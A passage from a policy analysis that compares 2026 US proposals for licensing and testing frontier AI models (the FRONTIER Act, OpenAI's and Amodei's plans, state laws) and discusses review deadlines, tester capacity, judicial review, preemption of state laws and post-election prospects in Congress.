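| State laws: California, New York, Illinois | Frontier developers; in California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The developer; an outside evaluator in Illinois | No wait before release; California wants most incident reports in 15 days | None | No order to appeal | These are the baseline |
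| Amodei, June | A compute threshold | A government agency or authorised private bodies | None in his outline | Yes, before or after release, for four risks | Unspecified safeguards against favouritism | Not in his outline |
| OpenAI, June | Undefined | CAISI | Yes; the developer may release once it passes | None | No order to appeal | Overrides laws on the same risks |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | $500 million in revenue and a top model | Licensed auditors, every six months | Disclosure before release, but no wait | None in published summaries | No order to appeal | Freezes laws on AI development for three years |
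| FRONTIER Act, July | 10^26 operations; heavier duties for big spenders | Annual auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | No wait; emergency orders expire after 45 or 90 days | Only for imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then federal courts in Washington, D.C. | Bars new state duties in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Full text unpublished | Adds audits for recursive self-improvement | Full text unpublished | Full text unpublished | Full text unpublished | Overrides only weaker laws |
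| Senate draft, September | The most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Unpublished | Yes, for certain unsafe models | Federal court | Overrides state AI laws |

The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply to companies that have over $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. That averages $333 million a year, a third of the annual threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest as an example, but still far more than most startups spend. The compute threshold is less clear for companies that build on someone else's model. Bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so a startup that adapted a very large open model might have to publish a report and disclose incidents. Congress could avoid this by counting only the startup's own computation.

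### Deadlines and staff

A fixed deadline limits delay because officials can't hold a model back by not deciding. It also makes favouritism harder, since every company faces the same maximum wait. Under OpenAI's version, the developer can proceed if the review is late, so an understaffed office would put public safety at risk. Khan observes that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

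Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and a team of testers needs 30 days for each model. One team could test 12 of the 20 models, and the other eight would go on sale without a complete test. Two teams could test all 20 if the models arrived evenly through the year, but developers often launch at about the same time in response to one another. The Great American AI Act draft would give CAISI $300 million over three years, or $5 million per model if CAISI spent all of it on testing 20 models a year. That could pay for serious testing, but CAISI would have to compete with AI companies to hire testers.

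The opposite rule would keep a model off the market until officials finish their review, which protects the public when the office is slow but makes developers bear the delay. Congress could also let the tester ask for one extension with written reasons, or pause the deadline while a developer withholds information. Either change would stop developers from stalling until the deadline passes, but would also give officials some room to delay a company they disliked.

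Private testers might work faster than a new government office. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire a licensed verifier to assess them continuously, so much of the work would be complete before launch. But a verifier that depends on a developer for income may hesitate to report bad news. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether verifiers remain independent. Khan thinks government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

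### Narrow risks and published tests

A short list of risks saves time because testers have less to examine. It also protects companies from political pressure. Under Amodei's plan, officials couldn't block a model for giving answers they disliked about an election. But a short list leaves out fraud, discrimination, invasions of privacy and any danger that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote it. The June order is narrower still. Its tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might pass through the review without anyone testing for that ability.

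A narrow category can still be vague. Khan notes that testers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two of the risks that OpenAI's plan covers. If a statute let officials block a model over either risk before testers could measure it, officials would have nearly as much discretion as they had in June. Leaving both risks out of the statute until they can be measured would remove that discretion, but it would also remove protection against what may be the gravest risks.

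Publishing the criteria lets a developer prepare for a review. Stern found that approvals of medical devices became considerably faster after the FDA published objective guidelines, and the same could happen with models. Published criteria would also help outsiders see whether two companies with similar results got the same decision. But a developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass without making it safer, and an attacker can learn which abilities the government can't yet detect. Officials could publish the thresholds and procedures while keeping the test questions secret. Outsiders would then have to trust that the secret tests were fair, or rely on a judge with a security clearance to inspect them.

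Criteria also take time to write. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set its main rules after consulting the public. That is 85% of the average time by which Chinese models lag American ones, and models will change in the meantime. Quicker revisions would keep the tests up to date but give companies less warning and the public less chance to object.

### What a court could have changed in June

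Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have had to explain the order against Fable and set conditions for lifting it. Anthropic could have asked for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have had to justify the restriction, and then gone to court. A narrow jailbreak might not have met the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, so they couldn't use export controls for that purpose.

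Even with these protections, a formal law can permit much longer delays than informal pressure caused in 2026, though the government would have to defend them. The Secretary could issue a first order without notice if the danger was too imminent to wait. That order could last 45 days and a final order another 90, for a total of 135 days. This is longer than the four-month open-model lag and seven times the longest estimate for the Fable ban. The Secretary could then renew the final order after making a new finding.

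Judicial review also carries safety risks. A judge who misunderstands the technical evidence might allow a dangerous model back on the market, and officials who expect to lose in court might not act in time. Requiring the government to prove its case protects developers most when the evidence is uncertain, which is also when caution may be most valuable. The right to sue also doesn't help companies that are too afraid of retaliation to use it.

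### Whether stronger state laws should survive

Technology companies want one national standard. Their trade association, CCIA, estimates from its own assumptions that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, with about $561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate covers a very wide range of laws (states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131), so it doesn't show what the three frontier laws cost.

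Those three laws can't stop a release, so overriding them wouldn't give developers back the time they lost in June and July, though it might save them some paperwork. It could also leave the public with less protection if Congress overrode the laws before CAISI had working tests. Khan considers this the main danger in OpenAI's plan, because Congress can override state law with one sentence, but building a testing system takes years.

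In a 16 June letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the three-year freeze in the draft Great American AI Act. Fiefia, who signed it, later told a Washington panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Trahan's November revision would instead set a federal minimum and let states keep more protective laws. States could then respond to new risks, but companies would not get the single standard they want. Someone would have to decide which law was more protective when, for instance, one state required more audits and another required faster incident reports.

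### Congress after the November elections

Congress has not passed any of these bills. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it again.

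Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of them may have been thinking about data centres near their homes, so the result isn't a clear mandate for licensing frontier models.

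The new Democratic majority is too small to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats are four short. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 67 votes in the Senate, 11 more than they have, and 290 in the House, 31 more than they have, to override him. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November, and losing his support could make Republican votes harder to find.

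Democrats also disagree among themselves. Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, wants to ban superintelligence permanently, while Trahan's bill would let developers continue under supervision. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed whether to override state laws or create a new Senate committee for AI. Until they do, the administration can use export controls against a model, as it did in June.
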